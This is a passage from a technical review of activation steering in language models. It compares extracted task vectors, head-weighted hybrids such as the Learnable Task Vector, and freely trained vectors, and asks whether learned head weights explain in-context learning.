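Gröger and colleagues tested three kinds of extracted vector: the mean difference between activations with and without the behaviour, the main direction of those differences, and the task vector. They injected each kind at either the best single layer or every layer, which makes six variants. They tuned the strength of each variant on 200 instructions, then counted whichever one scored best on the 800 test instructions, which favours extraction. Half of the variants act at every layer, as the trained vectors do, so a difference in injection sites cannot explain the result.

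However, none of the six is a function vector, so the comparison provides no evidence about selecting heads. Training also has an advantage on the cipher and the lookup table because their rules are arbitrary. The model cannot have learned them beforehand, but training on 400 examples can store them.

A second test used AxBench on Gemma-2-2B. This benchmark has 500 concepts that a steered model should bring into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Trained vectors scored 0.87, the best extracted vectors 0.21 and LoRA 0.91. Answers from the trained vectors were rated much higher than those from the best extracted vectors for concept presence (0.97 against 0.26) but lower for relevance (1.49 against 1.73). The other extracted vectors also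 produced more fluent answers, partly because they often changed very little.

Gröger and colleagues also compared their trained vectors with LoRA on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, this time applying LoRA in every layer. Mean accuracy was 74.6% for the vectors, 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. On tasks like these, a fixed vector per layer seems to be as accurate as fine-tuning whose effect can vary with the input, so a hybrid that matched unconstrained training would also match LoRA.

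One of their findings suggests a difficulty for hybrids. They compared the average change that demonstrations make to the hidden states with the average change that LoRA makes, and the two were nearly at right angles. LoRA's average change and the trained vectors, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of 0.64. Demonstrations and gradient descent evidently produce similar behaviour through different changes to the hidden states. A hybrid may therefore have to build its vector from head outputs that mostly point in different directions from the vector unconstrained training would find. A good hybrid is still possible, because reweighting the heads can give a direction other than their average, and different vectors can produce the same answer.

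### A start from demonstrations that slowed training down

In the same paper, Gröger and colleagues compared starting points on a language model, as Meral and colleagues did on image generators. They trained vectors to make OLMo-2-7B answer in languages with non-Latin scripts, 42 scripts in all. They used checkpoints saved during the model's pretraining and counted a script as learned if it appeared in most of 40 held-out answers. Some runs started from zero, and others from the average change that two demonstrations make to the hidden states.

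| Checkpoint | Started from zero (three seeds) | Started from demonstrations (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion tokens | 7, 7, 8 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 105 billion tokens | 41, 40, 38 | 33, 24, 29 |

Starting from vectors extracted from demonstrations made the result worse at both checkpoints. This is probably because those vectors produced none of the 42 scripts when added without training, and training then had to overcome them within a fixed 300 steps. A longer run might have removed the difference, and vectors from more demonstrations or a fully trained model might have been a better start. But people most want a warm start when the extracted vector doesn't work, because one that already works needs less training.

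The result makes it more important that Fu and colleagues' work on visual relations did not include a training run starting from zero, because their extracted vectors also had little effect before fine-tuning.

### Two hybrids in a direct comparison

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested free training against I2CL and the State Vector, though only I2CL is strictly a hybrid. On Llama-2-7B and SST-2, they inserted each method's vector at the last token of one layer at a time. Free training was more accurate at every layer.

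This comparison is much weaker evidence against hybrids than it appears. I2CL normally acts on every layer and every token of the query, and in Li and colleagues' ablations it lost much of its accuracy when they restricted either the layers or the tokens. Restricting the tokens and using only one layer leaves very little of the method. The State Vector likewise replaces the attention outputs of many consecutive layers. Yang and colleagues give this use of many layers as a reason for leaving both methods out of their main comparison, since they want to study a single vector. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that the appendix compares free training in its usual form with two methods restricted to far fewer layers than they normally use.

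SST-2 is also a narrow test because it has only two labels. A vector that favours the words "positive" and "negative" provides most of what the model needs for a valid answer. A fair comparison would test I2CL's full design against freely trained vectors at every layer and token, using the same examples and scoring method.

Training and evaluation together took 58 seconds for the freely trained vector, 66 for I2CL and 91 for the State Vector, so gradient descent isn't necessarily slower than extraction. But an eight-second difference on one dataset is no reason to choose free training over I2CL, especially since the times include evaluation.

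The appendix does not include learned head weights, and Saglam and colleagues did not include freely trained vectors, so neither result shows how the Learnable Task Vector would compare with unconstrained training.

### What a single fixed vector cannot express

Some tasks may be out of reach for any single vector, in which case better training or better components won't help. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue for such a limit using a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. They propose that an injected vector acts like one demonstration. In their model, the vector has an input half $x_v$ and an output half $y_v$, and the prediction for a query $x$ is proportional to

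$$y_v\,(x_v^\top x) = (y_v x_v^\top)\,x$$

The matrix $W=y_v x_v^\top$ has rank one, so every output it produces is a multiple of $y_v$. Dong and colleagues derive this for a vector that combines demonstrations, but it holds for any choice of the two halves, $x_v$ and $y_v$. In this model, training the vector by gradient descent therefore cannot remove the limit.

They then consider tasks that work in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b". The map must satisfy $Wx=y$ and $Wy=x$. Since every output is a multiple of the same vector, $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Then

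$$Wy = W(cx) = c\,Wx = cy = c^2x$$

This must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The only possible tasks of this kind are copying ($y=x$) and negation ($y=-x$).

In tests on Llama-7B, the pattern of failures looks much as predicted. The first two columns of numbers show the task vector's accuracy (%) in each direction separately, and the last two show accuracy on queries from both directions.

| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both | Ten demonstrations, both |
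|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| English and Spanish | 88 | 75 | 43 | 64 |
| Present tense and gerund | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73 | 83 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98 | 100 |

The vector often produced the right letter in the wrong case. It worked better on antonyms, and Dong and colleagues explain this by treating opposites as negations of each other.

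The experiment used only extracted vectors, so it cannot show that training would also fail. The theory is also too strict for real language models. If every output were a multiple of one vector, a task vector could not produce Paris for one country and Tokyo for another, or copy 26 different letters. Task vectors do both, so the later layers of a real model must do much more with an injected vector than the simplified model allows.

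Gröger and colleagues' results suggest the same. Their cipher is an arbitrary letter substitution, which no rank-one map could carry out, but fixed vectors still scored 0.80. They used one vector per layer at every token, so the result doesn't show what one vector at one site can do. Training a single vector to swap the case of letters would be a simple test of whether the limit holds outside the simplified model.

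Adding more vectors helps somewhat. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt with demonstrations, instead of only at the last arrow. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. With one vector and no demonstrations it scored 50.7%, so the demonstrations raised the score far more than the extra vectors did.

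The vectors are also limited by what the model already computes. Gröger and colleagues invented six rules that assign lists of made-up words to one of three answers, and trained vectors for each rule on four models. Before training, they checked whether a linear classifier could read the right answer from the unmodified model's hidden states. It could for three rules, including one based on the first letter and one based on the number of words, and the vectors for those rules reached 70% to 100% accuracy on new lists. For the number of letters, the number of vowels and random labels, both the classifier and the vectors were near chance (33%). LoRA did a little better on vowels, with up to 55% at rank 64.

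This suggests that a fixed vector can make a model use something it already represents but cannot add a missing computation. The same limit should apply to the Learnable Task Vector, which also adds only fixed vectors. Park and colleagues' mixing weights and I2CL's $\beta$ scalars also rescale the model's own outputs, so this limit may not apply to them.

### A controlled test

A test of hybrids against free training should change only the way the vector comes about. Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient model, since Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used it. Every method would add one vector per layer at the last token of the same zero-shot prompts and minimise the same cross-entropy on the right answers. Five versions would be enough:

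| Version | What training adjusts | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted | One overall strength for the equal-weight sum of head means | 1 |
| Weighted | One weight for every head mean | 1,024 |
| Random components | One weight for every random vector | 1,024 |
| Warm start | Every entry, starting from the extracted vectors | 131,072 |
| Free | Every entry, starting from zero | 131,072 |

The third version replaces each head's mean output with a random vector of the same length. Without this control, a good result for the weighted version could mean only that any 1,024 adjustable directions are enough. This is a serious possibility, because Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded even when restricted to a very small set of parameters. Head means from an unrelated task would be a stricter control, since they have the typical directions of real head outputs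 but the wrong content.

Using one vector per layer also makes a benefit from the components easier to detect. The 32 head means in a layer span less than 1% of the 4,096 dimensions, so their directions matter a lot. If all 1,024 means went into a single layer, they could span a quarter of the space, and random vectors might do nearly as well.

The number of labelled examples should range from about ten to 1,000, counting demonstrations, since they are labelled too. Each version needs its own learning rate, chosen on validation data, as Gröger and colleagues did for every combination of model, method and task. Several training seeds and larger test sets would also help. Yang and colleagues' capital-city test has only 97 countries, so an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

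Training loss is worth reporting alongside accuracy because it would show the reason for any accuracy advantage the weighted version has over the free version. If the weighted version's training loss is lower, that would mean free training hadn't finished. If it is higher, that would mean the restriction had prevented overfitting.

The results could come out in several ways:

- If the weighted version matches free training and the random components fall far behind, head outputs contain nearly everything a good steering vector needs. $R$ would be close to 1, and it would make sense to study the weights.
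- If random components do as well as head means, the demonstrations contribute nothing beyond a limit on the number of parameters. The weights would then have no particular connection to what the heads do.
- If the extracted version catches up once its strength is right, separate weights are unnecessary, and much of the published gap comes from badly scaled vectors.
- If the weighted version leads with ten or 30 examples and free training leads with 1,000, the choice between them depends on how many labels someone has. The crossing point would be the most useful number in the whole experiment.
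- If the warm start beats the start from zero only when examples are scarce, the extracted vector probably supplies information that the labels don't. But if another task's vector works as well as a start, the benefit comes from something general, such as a suitable length or a push towards short answers.

Repeating the experiment with injection at one site, and again at every token, would show whether the methods' ranking depends on the injection sites. The tasks should include swapping case and a few other two-way mappings, where one vector at one site is most likely to fail.

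The last comparison uses tasks that played no role in training. One can combine head weights learned on translation into French and German with head means from Spanish demonstrations, without any training on Spanish. A freely trained vector has no head means to replace, so one can only add it unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried this with a vector trained on SNLI. It scored at most 1.3% on the three word tasks, zero on SST-2 and TREC, and 46.2% on RTE, which shares the labels "true" and "false" with SNLI. The RTE score is slightly below what guessing between the two labels would give, so the vector seems to have transferred little besides the labels.

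A hybrid whose learned weights worked on new tasks would be useful even if unconstrained training beat it on every task with enough labels. The same weights could turn a few demonstrations of any new task into a steering vector, without gradient descent for that task. If the weights failed on new tasks, each task would need its own training run, and unconstrained training would be the simpler choice wherever it was at least as accurate.

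## Whether the learned weights explain the model

Every weight in a Learnable Task Vector belongs to an identifiable attention head, so the vector looks easier to interpret than a freely trained one. How much the weights explain depends on what one claims for them:

- Composition: the vector consists of known pieces of the model's activity on demonstrations.
- Importance: heads with larger weights contribute more to the vector's effect.
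- Mechanism: the weights describe what the model itself does when it learns from demonstrations.

Restricting the vector to weighted head outputs guarantees only that it is made of head outputs, which is true even of random weights before training. Evidence is needed to show that a head is important to the vector's effect, or that the model uses that head when it works from real demonstrations. Either can be true without the other. A head could dominate the vector but do little in that setting. The model could also rely on a head that gets a small weight because another head in the sum supplies the same information.

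Saglam and colleagues want to approximate the weights that the model implicitly uses to represent a task. It isn't obvious that such weights exist. In a normal forward pass, the model adds every head's output to the residual stream with a weight of exactly 1. Some heads matter more than others because their outputs are longer, or because later layers respond more to their directions. "True" weights would therefore have to mean something like how strongly the answer depends on each head, which one can measure without training any weights.

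### No visible pattern

The learned weights all lay between −3 and 3 across tasks. Saglam and colleagues plotted them as heatmaps and saw no meaningful pattern. They suggest that any structure may be "subtle and challenging to detect visually".

The range of the learned weights is barely informative, because the weights start as draws from a standard normal distribution. For one of the small GPT-2 models, which needs 96 weights, all the initial values fall between −3 and 3 about 77% of the time. For GPT-J, which needs 448, only about one initial value falls outside that range on average. If the learning rate in the paper's appendix is right, the regression heatmaps would mostly show this initial noise.

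The language weights were trained for long enough to move far from their starting values, but they could still contain a lot of noise from initialization, because training barely changes the weights along flat directions of the loss. Plotting the difference between the trained and initial weights would remove this noise, and starting every weight at zero would avoid it.

The missing pattern is therefore weak evidence either way. It does not support the idea that training recovered the model's own weights, but noise in the learned weights could hide a real pattern in the heatmap.

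### Different weights for the same vector

A more basic problem is that the same steering vector can have many sets of weights. Suppose one head in a layer has the mean output $m$, with length 1, and another has the mean output $2m$. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=1$ then produce exactly the vector $m$:

| Weights | Length of each head's contribution | Vector without head 1 | Vector without head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
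| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 | $m$ |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 and 1 | $m$ | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 3 and 2 | $-2m$ | $3m$ |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.8 | $0.8m$ | $0.2m$ |

The model behaves identically in all four cases. Someone reading the weights would conclude that only head 1 matters, that only head 2 matters, that head 2 works against the task, or that both heads help. (A negative weight can also arise from cancelling an unwanted part of another head's output, as in the earlier example.)

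Restricting the weights to between zero and one would rule out (3, −1) but none of the other three. Penalising the size of the weights would leave a single answer, but which one depends on the penalty. Penalising the sum of squared weights selects (0.2, 0.4), while penalising the sum of absolute weights selects (0, 0.5). There is no more reason to think that one describes the model than the other, because the choice of penalty reflects the researcher's preference.

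Exact multiples are unlikely, because a layer of GPT-J has only 16 head means in 4,096 dimensions. But head means that are nearly parallel cause almost the same problem. If two heads have mean outputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, the weights (1, 0) give $(1,0)$ and the weights (−1, 2) give $(1,0.2)$. These vectors may be close enough to have the same effect.

Using one set of weights for many tasks should reduce the ambiguity. If $A_f$ contains a layer's head means for task $f$, a change $\delta$ in the weights leaves every vector unchanged only if $A_f\delta=0$ for all the tasks. Two heads whose means are parallel for French translation may not have parallel means for antonyms. The regression weights of Saglam and colleagues have this advantage because they are shared across thousands of functions, but each language task has its own weights.

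### Lengths and layers

Comparing raw weights across heads is also misleading because head outputs differ in length. A head with a weight of 0.5 and a mean output of length 10 contributes more than a head with a weight of 2 and a mean output of length 1, because the first adds a vector of length 5 and the second adds one of length 2.

Hidden states also have very different scales at different layers, so a contribution of length 5 could dominate the residual stream in an early layer and be negligible in a late one. Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce a trained vector's effect by adding a separate piece at every later layer. This worked less well than adding everything at one layer, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing a suitable scale for each piece.

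Layers can also offset each other. If a Learnable Task Vector adds $u$ after layer 5 and $-u$ after layer 6, the second addition cancels the first, except for the first's effect on layer 6's output. The heatmap would still show large weights in both layers.

Such trade-offs could be common, because a vector's effect seems to pass through the later layers in a roughly linear way. Yang and colleagues fitted one matrix per injection layer to predict how a freely trained vector changes the final hidden state on SST-2. They used this matrix to construct a substitute vector, which performed about as well as the original for most layers. If the same approximation holds for small vectors added at every layer, with $M_\ell$ the matrix for layer $\ell$, the total change in the final state is about

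$$\Delta h_L \approx \sum_{\ell} M_\ell A_\ell w_\ell$$

and only this sum affects the answer. Different sets of layer weights with the same sum would be indistinguishable from their results.

The loss then discards more information. Suppose that in a two-label task, the change is the same for every prompt and the loss depends only on the scores of the two labels. Two numbers would then determine the loss, and changing GPT-J's weights along 446 of their 448 directions would not affect it. Real training constrains the weights more, because prompts differ and the loss involves every word in the vocabulary, but a single task may still constrain individual weights very little.

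### Checks that would make the weights more credible

The simplest check is to train the weights several times, with different random starts and different demonstrations, and compare both the weights and the vectors they produce. If the vectors agree but the weights don't, the weights are not unique. If the vectors also differ while accuracy stays the same, the loss doesn't determine the vector either. Agreement between weights would make them worth reading, provided that the starting values really varied. (The scalars of I2CL come out similar in repeated runs, but every run starts from the same values.)

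Multiplying each weight by the length of its mean output corrects for differences between heads in the same layer. For comparisons across layers, one should also divide by the typical length of the residual stream:

$$c_{\ell j}=\frac{|w_{\ell j}|\,\lVert \bar a_{\ell j}\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

This still ignores direction. In the table above, the weights (3, −1) give both heads long contributions that mostly cancel.

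Ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and measuring the damage, tests importance more directly. The details determine which claim it tests:

- Setting a head's weight to zero shows how much this particular vector relies on the head.
- Retraining the other weights afterwards shows whether another head can replace it. In the example with parallel means, removing either head does no lasting damage, since the other can still produce $m$.
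- Removing the head from the model itself, on ordinary prompts with demonstrations and no steering vector, shows whether in-context learning relies on it.

Only the ablation on ordinary prompts gives evidence about the model's mechanism. A positive result would be a strong correlation between the contributions $c_{\ell j}$ and the few-shot accuracy lost by removing each head. Removing heads in groups would also help, because a head can appear useless when removed alone if another head compensates for it.

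The weights should also bear some relation to the average indirect effect, since both come from restoring mean head outputs on prompts with shuffled labels. To first order, replacing head output $a$ with the mean $\bar a$ changes the probability $p$ of the right answer by

$$\Delta p\approx -p\,g^\top(\bar a-a)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. If a head weight starts at zero, its first gradient step is proportional to $-g^\top\bar a$. Early in training, the weights would therefore tend to follow the indirect effects because the two calculations are so similar. A correlation between them would be reassuring but would not count as independent evidence.

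A correlation over all heads may be low even when the two measures agree on the heads that matter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that average indirect effects in four Llama and Qwen models are close to zero for most heads and far above zero for a few. The order of the hundreds of heads near zero is mostly noise. A better comparison is the share of the total contribution that comes from the top 2% of heads, with randomly chosen heads as a baseline.

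Poor agreement would not show that the weights are wrong, either, since the two measures should differ where heads duplicate or complement each other.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

If a weight passes these checks, the next step is to find out what its head does. One well-studied type is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "A B … A", it would help the model predict "B". Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with function-vector heads, the ones with the highest average indirect effect, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

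The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank about as high for the function-vector score.

This correlation confounded earlier ablation studies. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, but when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably when they kept the top induction heads intact. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so the result doesn't depend on using the same tasks for both.

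Labelling a head an "induction head" may not explain why training gave it a large weight. A head with a strong induction score could have a large weight because it also carries task information. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare heads that have similar induction scores but carry different amounts of task information, or vice versa.

A head's role can also change during pretraining. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later decline, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. The same position in a heatmap can therefore represent a head with different roles at two checkpoints of the same model.

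### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

To do a classification task in context, a model must at least recognise which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and work out which one fits the query. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these task recognition and task learning, and look for attention heads that specialise in each.

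Their scores use the unembedding vectors $u_y$, which the model multiplies with its final hidden state to get a score for each possible next token $y$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of the labels. For a head with output $a$ and a query with correct label $y$, the scores are

$$\text{recognition}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \text{learning}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\ne y}\; a^\top(u_y-u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

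where $y'$ runs over the wrong labels. A head scores high on recognition if its output points strongly towards the labels in general, and high on learning if the part pointing towards the labels favours the correct one.

Suppose "positive" has the unembedding vector $(1,0,0)$ and "negative" has $(0,1,0)$. A head that outputs $(2,2,0)$ on a positive review has a recognition score of 2.83 and a learning score of zero, because it raises both labels equally. A head that outputs $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ has a recognition score of 0.71 but a learning score of 1.41.

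On Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads left most answers valid but reduced accuracy by about 30%. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, and the learning heads attend more to the query. Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts destroys the mapping from text to label. With the texts scrambled, removing the learning heads did almost no harm, as one would expect if those heads carry that mapping.

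(Removing induction heads looked much like removing recognition heads. This need not conflict with the results of Yin and Steinhardt, because the top 10% of induction heads rank on average within about the top 20% for recognition, so removing them also removes useful recognition heads.)

Because of this distinction, a head's learned weight can fail to reflect its role in in-context learning. The components of a Learnable Task Vector are head outputs averaged over many prompts. On a negative review, the learning head in the example would output $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, and averaging over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews would give the zero vector. No weight could recover the head's output from that average, even if the model relied on this head for every answer. A recognition head that always outputs $(2,2,0)$ would have that same vector as its average.

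This may be one reason why, in Yang, Cho and Inoue's zero-shot classification tests, steering vectors made from recognition heads gave good accuracy and those made from learning heads gave much lower accuracy. They offer a different explanation, that zero-shot prompts fail mainly because the model lacks information about the possible labels. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, the vectors from learning heads worked best.

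The training prompts should also affect the weights. On zero-shot prompts, recognition heads can lower the loss by supplying the possible labels, but on prompts with shuffled labels they have less to add. The same head could therefore get a large weight in one setup and a small one in the other, even though its role in ordinary in-context learning is the same. Training the weights on each kind of prompt and comparing them would show how large this effect is.

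Recognition heads were fairly consistent across the seven datasets, while learning heads varied. If the learned weights reflect this division, some should be similar for all classification tasks and others should be specific to one task. Comparing the heatmaps to find shared weights would be more informative than looking for a pattern in each one separately.

### Heads that represent a concept without producing the answer

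Opiełka and colleagues asked whether the heads that drive in-context learning represent a task in a general way. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple choice in English.

They ranked heads once by average indirect effect and once by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. The second method checks whether the outputs are more similar when two prompts share a relation, whatever their format. In each of the four models, the two rankings shared no heads in the top five and between zero and four in the top 20. They overlap more further down. For Llama-3.1-8B, they share 28 of the top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

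Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when extracted from different formats, and they also steered the model differently. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, then steered it towards the antonym. With "salty" as the query, the vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in its prompts began with one. Vectors made from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

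A large learned weight may therefore mark a head that helps produce answers in a certain format, and a small weight doesn't show that a head lacks information about the task. The format-independent heads had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so a loss computed on such prompts would do little to increase their weights. They could amplify a relation already present in the prompt but not introduce one. It is uncertain whether the model uses them at all in ordinary in-context learning, and Opiełka and colleagues consider the possibility that they are only a backup.

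Training weights on several formats at once would favour heads that work in all of them. One could also train the weights on open questions, then replace the head means with those from multiple-choice prompts. If accuracy collapsed, the weights would depend on the format as well as the task.

### Breaking a function vector down by example

A head's mean output is itself a mixture of contributions from the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, separate them by letting the last token attend to only one demonstration and the query. This gives a smaller function vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. They then approximate the function vector of the full prompt as

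$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i v_i$$

and fit one weight $\omega_i$ for each position in the prompt, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

On Gemma-2-2B, the approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real function vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Injecting the approximation into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

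An attention head always outputs a weighted sum over tokens, so some additivity is expected. The success of fixed position weights across many prompts is more informative. However, these weights change when the demonstrations can attend to one another. When some demonstrations were ambiguous, such as a pair that fits both copying and a change of letters, attention between demonstrations made the function-vector heads concentrate more on the clear examples.

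A weight in a Learnable Task Vector multiplies the whole mixture:

$$w_j\bar a_j\approx w_j\sum_i \omega_{ij}\,\bar a_{ij}$$

where $\bar a_{ij}$ is head $j$'s average output from the demonstration at position $i$. It can strengthen or weaken a head, but it can't make the head rely more on a clear example than on an ambiguous one. The meaning of the weight also depends on the prompts behind the average. Adding demonstrations or making them less ambiguous could change the mean output and therefore the best weight, with no change in the model.

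The position weights of Wang and colleagues are more likely than the head weights to describe in-context learning, because they are fitted to reproduce activations that the model itself computes. Head weights that are fitted to the right answers are trained only to improve accuracy. The individual position weights may still be hard to determine, since demonstrations of the same task could produce similar vectors.

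### Breaking a task vector down by function

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, apply the distinction between recognition and learning to a complete task vector. They construct one direction from the sum of the label unembedding vectors and another from the difference between the correct label and the others. Projecting the task vector onto these directions gives a recognition part $v_R$, a learning part $v_L$ and a remainder $v_\perp$. They then adjust two coefficients:

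$$u(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha v_R+\beta v_L+v_\perp$$

Setting both to 1 returns the original vector. A search over values between 0 and 2 uses 42 evaluations per layer and rescales every candidate to the same relative length, so only its direction matters. On four classification datasets, the tuned vectors were more accurate than the originals in many of the settings tested, mainly in the middle and later layers. For two Llama models, the improvement largely held on new examples.

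Two named coefficients are much easier to interpret than 448 unnamed weights. But Horiba and colleagues also tried random directions in place of the two meaningful ones, and tuning those sometimes improved accuracy substantially, though the meaningful directions gave larger and more reliable gains. Better accuracy after tuning is therefore not enough to show that the tuned parts have the roles their names suggest, and the same caution applies to head weights.

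The learning part is a fixed vector, so in tasks with two labels its direct effect on the output favours the same label for every query. Increasing $\beta$ could therefore improve accuracy by correcting a bias towards the other label, without helping the model judge individual reviews. Later layers may make the vector's effect depend on the query, but the direct effect is a simpler explanation to rule out first.

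### Analysing freely trained vectors

This case for free training depends on freely trained vectors being at least partly interpretable. Yang and colleagues show that one can learn quite a lot about them after training.

Five vectors were trained for each of seven tasks, and all 35 were compared. Vectors for the same task were similar, and vectors for different tasks were mostly distinct. The main exception was SNLI and RTE, which share labels. The clustering was strong in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B but only moderate in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Freely trained vectors therefore did fairly well on a form of repeated-run check, which would also be very useful for head weights.

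Adding two vectors can also combine their tasks. Adding a vector for English–French translation to one that turns masculine nouns into feminine ones made the model turn "actor" into "actrice". On this combined task, steering with the sum was more accurate than both zero-shot prompting and ordinary in-context learning.

To find out how a vector $\theta$ takes effect, Yang and colleagues follow it through the later attention heads. When a head attends to the last token, it multiplies the added vector by its value and output matrices. They add up the results for all heads in later layers,

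$$\theta_{\text{heads}}=\sum_{\ell,j}W^O_{\ell j}W^V_{\ell j}\,\theta$$

rescale the sum to the length of $\theta$, and inject it at the original site in place of $\theta$. If heads carry most of the vector's effect, the sum should have a similar effect on the answer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered much of the accuracy gain. A similar reconstruction from MLPs recovered far less and added nothing to the one from heads. The reconstruction from heads also worked on four other models but failed on the remaining three: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-70B. This may be because the formula gives every head the same weight, while in the model each head's contribution also depends on its attention weight on the last token. Multiplying each term by its measured attention weight would be an easy refinement.

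Ablation gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues estimate each head's influence on the right answer by multiplying the size of its output by the size of the gradient with respect to that output. On all eight models, zeroing the top 10% of heads reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random heads. Many of the influential heads are in the layers just after the injection site, and they attend to the end of the prompt, where the vector is, more than random heads do. Since the method picks heads for their estimated effect on the answer, removing them should do some damage. Removing the same heads when the model is given few-shot prompts without a vector would show whether in-context learning relies on them too.

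The heads that Yang and colleagues identify read a vector already in the residual stream. They differ from the heads that a Learnable Task Vector weights, which write task information into the stream when the prompt contains demonstrations. A full account of in-context learning must cover both kinds of head, and the learned weights provide no direct information about the heads that read the vector.

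One can even ask afterwards how much of a freely trained vector the head means could have supplied. With $A$ the matrix of a layer's head means, the closest weighted sum has the weights

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert\theta-Aw\rVert^2$$

If $A\hat w$ accounted for far more of the squared length of $\theta$ than the 0.8% expected for a random vector in Llama-3.1-8B, free training would have found a direction related to the demonstrations. Injecting $A\hat w$ and the remainder $\theta-A\hat w$ separately would then show which part produces the effect, which may not be the longer one. The weights $\hat w$ would have the same ambiguities as trained ones, but the length of the remainder would show how much of $\theta$ they leave out.
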